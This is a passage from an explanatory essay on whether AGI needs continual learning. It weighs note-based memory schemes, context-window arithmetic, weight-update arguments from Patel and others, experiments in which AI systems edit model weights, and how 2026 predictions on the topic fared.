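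This is a case of a machine forming a concept, keeping it and building on it, so it counts against any claim that no machine could. But the program's domains were very narrow, including lists, simple drawings, towers of blocks and short formulas. People chose the basic operations and supplied sets of tasks with a lot in common. Finding the $n$th largest number was new to the program, but programmers had known how to do it for decades.

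DreamCoder could build on its concepts because it saved each one as an operation that every later search could use. Modern models cover far more subjects but have no built-in equivalent. A library of Lean definitions could serve the same purpose, since a model could add a definition today and use it in a proof next year. So far, AI systems are not very good at writing such libraries. Tao says they may prove the same statement repeatedly instead of writing one general lemma that covers every case. He attributes this to training that mostly rewards code for compiling, so developers might improve the libraries by also rewarding definitions that turn out to be useful in later work.

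## Could AGI be reached without a model that learns on the job?

A library of saved definitions would let later models use an idea without changing their weights. Some people think the same approach would work for nearly everything a model needs to learn. The context window would hold the current work, notes would carry lessons between sessions, and every few months a new model, trained partly on earlier models' output, would take over. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" in his newsletter, according to Transformer. He meant that it is an irresistible puzzle that companies don't need to solve, because larger and better systems will end up behaving as if they learn continually.

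### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, describes the proposal in some detail. When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories, such as which language a client prefers, and a full account of what it did and learned. The memories go into the context window of every later session. The full account stays on disk, where the model can consult it.

Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs up to 500,000 of them. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories and the model does ten tasks a day, the remaining space lasts

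$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. In the essay's scenario, a new model arrives after about 50 days, inherits the memories, and condenses them. Together with a longer window, this might add another 50 days.

Whether this can go on depends on how much each new model compresses. Suppose it halves everything in the store, and the store then grows by 500,000 tokens before the next release. If $S_n$ is the size of the store just before release $n$, then

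$$S_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} S_n + 500{,}000.$$

The store starts at 500,000 tokens and grows towards a million, but never exceeds it. A window of 1.5 million tokens would therefore be enough indefinitely, and several companies already offer windows of about that size. But after ten releases, the 10,000 tokens from the first day have shrunk to about ten, which is enough to point to a file but not to explain an idea. It would make sense to keep some notes whole and delete others, but on average old lessons would have to move to the disk, and the model would have to look them up at the right time.

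The essay acknowledges that models aren't yet good at writing or using memories. To write a useful memory, a model has to identify which of its information a fresh copy of itself would lack. To use one, it has to recognise when the memory is irrelevant. The essay reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up notes unrelated to the conversation.

The proposed remedy is to train models to write and use notes. A model does a task and writes notes $m$, and then fresh copies attempt $n$ more tasks with those notes. One could write the reward as

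$$R = r_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(m) - \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $r_0$ is the score on the first task, $r_i(m)$ are the later scores, and the last term penalises long notes. The author would make about 89% of the later tasks similar to the first, 10% unrelated, and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

Nobody has tested this particular scheme. Shao and colleagues' results make it fairly plausible, since reinforcement learning made a model much better at handling its own context, though only within a task. *Continual Learning Bench* is less encouraging. Models with a notepad gained less from experience than the same models did with their whole history in the window, and the history of a long job would not fit there.

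Notes also have a commercial advantage, because every customer can share the same weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from August 2026, Patel estimates that a large model uses its hardware efficiently only when producing more than about 2,400 pieces of text at once. One person running a private version of the weights might need over a hundred times as much computing power for the same work. If small adapters could hold enough information, they would avoid most of that extra computation.

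### What the notes leave out

Patel thinks AI systems will need to learn on the job, but he gives the opposing case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). People often say that new employees take six months to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, a model wouldn't need to change its weights.

At the rate in the example, though, a model would process five million tokens a day, or about 900 million in six months. Its memories would total 1.8 million tokens, or one for every 500 tokens of experience, so what it could recall would depend almost entirely on what it had written down.

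Storing more of the original text would soon become impractical. Patel uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, whose key-value cache grows by 320 kilobytes for every token. At that rate, 500,000 tokens of memories would take up about 160 gigabytes, more than the 140 gigabytes of the model's own weights. In training, by contrast, the weights absorbed 15 trillion tokens, which works out at

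$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}.$$

The cache uses about 35 million times as much space per token as the weights do. Patel acknowledges that engineers have found many ways to shrink the cache, so the figure is not a fixed limit. But a cache that adds an entry for every token will keep growing with experience, while the weights stay the same size.

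Patel also thinks that compressing experience into the weights helps a model generalise, because it can't keep every detail and has to find the pattern. His evidence is that some people with extraordinary recall of numbers or nonsense syllables struggle with abstractions and metaphors. A few unusual cases in humans are weak evidence about neural networks, and small updates to models have not shown the benefit so far. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained facts about disasters into a model's weights, it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than when it had the article in its context. Patel's claim may still be true of training on years of material, which none of those experiments tested.

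Patel's best argument is that nobody can repeat some kinds of experience. Developers can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task, each with its own copy of the software, and reinforce whatever worked, but Amazon would block a thousand copies going through the same checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming, although success is easy to check in both cases. Developers can build imitation websites, but they can't build an imitation election or a realistic copy of a company's first five years. In those cases, the result arrives long after the decisions, and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered.

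This is a good reason to doubt that companies can train a model in advance for every job. It is also a problem for Patel's own solution, because updating the weights usually takes a huge number of examples. The programming tool Cursor keeps retraining the model that suggests edits, using more than 400 million requests a day, but that model learns only which suggestions people accept. A model learning a lawyer's job might have only a few dozen cases a year to learn from.

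Patel hopes that self-distillation will help models learn more from each session. He also suggests "dreaming", where a model would practise in simulations it builds of its work. A program called EfficientZero did something similar with Atari, simulating dozens of games for every step of the real one, and Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after two hours of real play. He calls the idea much more speculative for ordinary work, because an office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game. Patel has identified something that notes leave out, but it is not yet clear that changing the weights would capture it.

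In a similar argument about chess, a commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* said that a model can learn the rules from its context window but shows no sign of learning to play like the best humans that way. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes at an invented game, and a fresh copy would then play better. Both could be right, because written advice helps beginners a lot and experts much less. Abstract ideas involve knowledge that is easy to write down, such as the definition of an eigenvector, and knowledge that is harder to write down, such as when to look for one, which is more like recognising a promising position in chess.

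### Learning through successors

*Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that notes give a model information but don't make it more intelligent. It relies on the next generation of models for gains in intelligence. This part of the proposal is also the best answer to Byrnes's objection to frozen weights.

If a model works out the beginnings of a new field, its developer could train a successor on the results. The successor could recognise the new concepts in its early layers, leaving its later layers free for the next idea. Repeating this could extend the chain of concepts much further than a single context window allows, provided each model learns the new material properly from what may be a small amount of text.

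According to the essay, the difference from true continual learning would disappear if the time between models shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour. But new releases don't always contain new knowledge. One commenter, who recommended publishing notes where AI companies will collect them so that future models learn them in training, mentioned that Claude Opus 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, nearly a year before the comment. An idea published after that date was not in the weights, however many versions the company had released since.

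Many ideas that people learn at work never become public. Another commenter pointed out that businesses can't let AI companies train on all their internal records. The author answered that private information can stay in the notes, outside the training data. That works for a company's procedures and the reasons behind its decisions, but not for private knowledge that nobody can put into words, such as an editor's sense of what will keep an audience interested.

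Specialised models might fill part of this gap. A third commenter suggested that a legal AI company could fine-tune a model for law, then for one country's law, then for a particular firm and its departments. A large firm might have enough data for this, but the commenter conceded that the economics would be harder for someone like Patel, who runs a podcast.

### Could AI systems find the missing method?

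Even if AGI has to learn on the job, the systems that help invent it may not have to. Companies are trying to automate AI research, which includes finding better ways for models to learn.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, mentions this possibility in passing. It says that the number of AI researchers is already growing at an unprecedented rate, and that growth will speed up once AI systems can contribute. Its main argument is about how long major advances take. The essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Transformers are nine years old. In a common version of the rule, the probability of waiting more than $t$ further years for an equally important advance is

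$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{9}{9 + t}.$$

This gives a 50% chance of an advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. So even someone who is sure that language models can never become AGI should take seriously the chance that a replacement will appear soon. The essay adds that companies could scale it up quickly because they already have the computers.

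The rule's result depends heavily on what one counts, however. Another advance as important as the transformer might not solve learning on the job. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago and are still working on it. Using 35 years instead of 9 moves the 25% point from three years to about twelve. The essay gives a good reason not to assume that a new method is decades away, but its figures are rough.

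Some evidence suggests that AI systems can already make useful edits to other models' weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The edit fixed a known bug. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who was not involved, says Astra could probably do this only because its training covered earlier experiments by people. The models it worked on were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

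Fan and colleagues' model submitted an edit to its own weights in three of eight sessions. The Rio Times points out that every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate.

An AI system that can't build on its own ideas for months may struggle to invent a learning method by itself. But if researchers keep choosing the direction, as OpenAI's staff did in the Navier–Stokes project, AI systems could speed up the search for a learning method long before they could sustain the whole search alone.

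### What happened to the predictions for 2026

Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". His February 2026 interview with Patel dealt partly with whether continual learning was necessary at all. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, Amodei found the differences between how models and people learn interesting but thought they probably didn't matter. This is much closer to the argument that AGI could be reached without continual learning.

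His colleague Sholto Douglas was bolder, predicting a satisfying solution in 2026, though people can disagree about what is satisfying. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, described a stricter standard to Transformer. He said that to learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb what it learns without overwriting old memories.

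No publicly known system met that standard by early December 2026, but some products and experiments had come closer. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has a platform that retrains open models on feedback from customers' work applications, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The models learn from real work, but the founders insist on keeping people in control of the training, and having paying customers doesn't show how much a model retains after many rounds of retraining.

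Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a method called Synapse, in which one language model writes articles, questions and sample answers for training another. They tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035. According to Inc. Russia, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods. The gap was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. However, the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and nobody had yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

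In August, Patel wrote about continual learning as something in the future, and there is still no clear public evidence of it in any leading model. Douglas's prediction therefore looks wrong, unless a company has made an advance it hasn't disclosed or "satisfying" includes long contexts and notes. Even if those count, the best system on *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience. Amodei's statement is harder to refute, because he gave no date, and a problem that is easier than it seems can still take several years to solve.

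### One model, a system or a succession

In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods that change the model and methods that change the harness. They concluded that AGI is still a long way off and that longer context, larger memory and more skills will not be enough to reach it. They accept that harnesses already do part of the job of continual learning, but object that people usually make the improvements, that systems which improve themselves are still immature, and that notes or tools built for one project transfer poorly to another.

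The objection about people is getting weaker as agents write more of their own notes and tools. A file of notes about one company may be useless at another, but a new model can read it immediately. A customer who had trained that knowledge into an old model's weights would have to train the new one again. Hou and colleagues' example of a faulty summary closely matches Patel's complaint about Claude Code, so it adds little independent support.

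Their conclusion also depends on what they mean by AGI, which includes the ability to expand one's own capabilities. The answer changes with the system one has in mind:

| What counts as the AGI | How it keeps a new idea | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model with fixed weights | In the context window, until the session ends | Anything it learns after release |
| A model with its harness | In notes and files that it rereads | Skills that are hard to write down, and perhaps long chains of new concepts |
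| A succession of models | In the weights of later models | Recent or private ideas, and experience too scarce to train on |

A model with fixed weights can't, by itself, pass a test that requires it to remember last month's work, so if AGI is defined as a single model that passes such tests, it requires learning on the job. A model with a harness that saves its notes can already pass some of these tests. It might match a capable adult in jobs where people can write down most of what they know, even if Byrnes is right that it could never develop a whole new science from its notes.

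A succession of models could develop a new science, because the weights change from one generation to the next. Learning a particular workplace this way would be slow, but each model could keep notes in the meantime. The models still couldn't learn private know-how that nobody can write down and that produces too little data for training. Nobody has measured how much ordinary work depends on such knowledge. The answer matters more to employers than to mathematicians, whose definitions and proofs are public and written down.

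People also do much of the work in a succession of models today. They choose the training data, run the training and decide when to release the next model. If this continues, the succession may sustain ideas for decades, but partly through the work of the company that runs it. A stricter definition of AGI would require the AI systems to do that work too.
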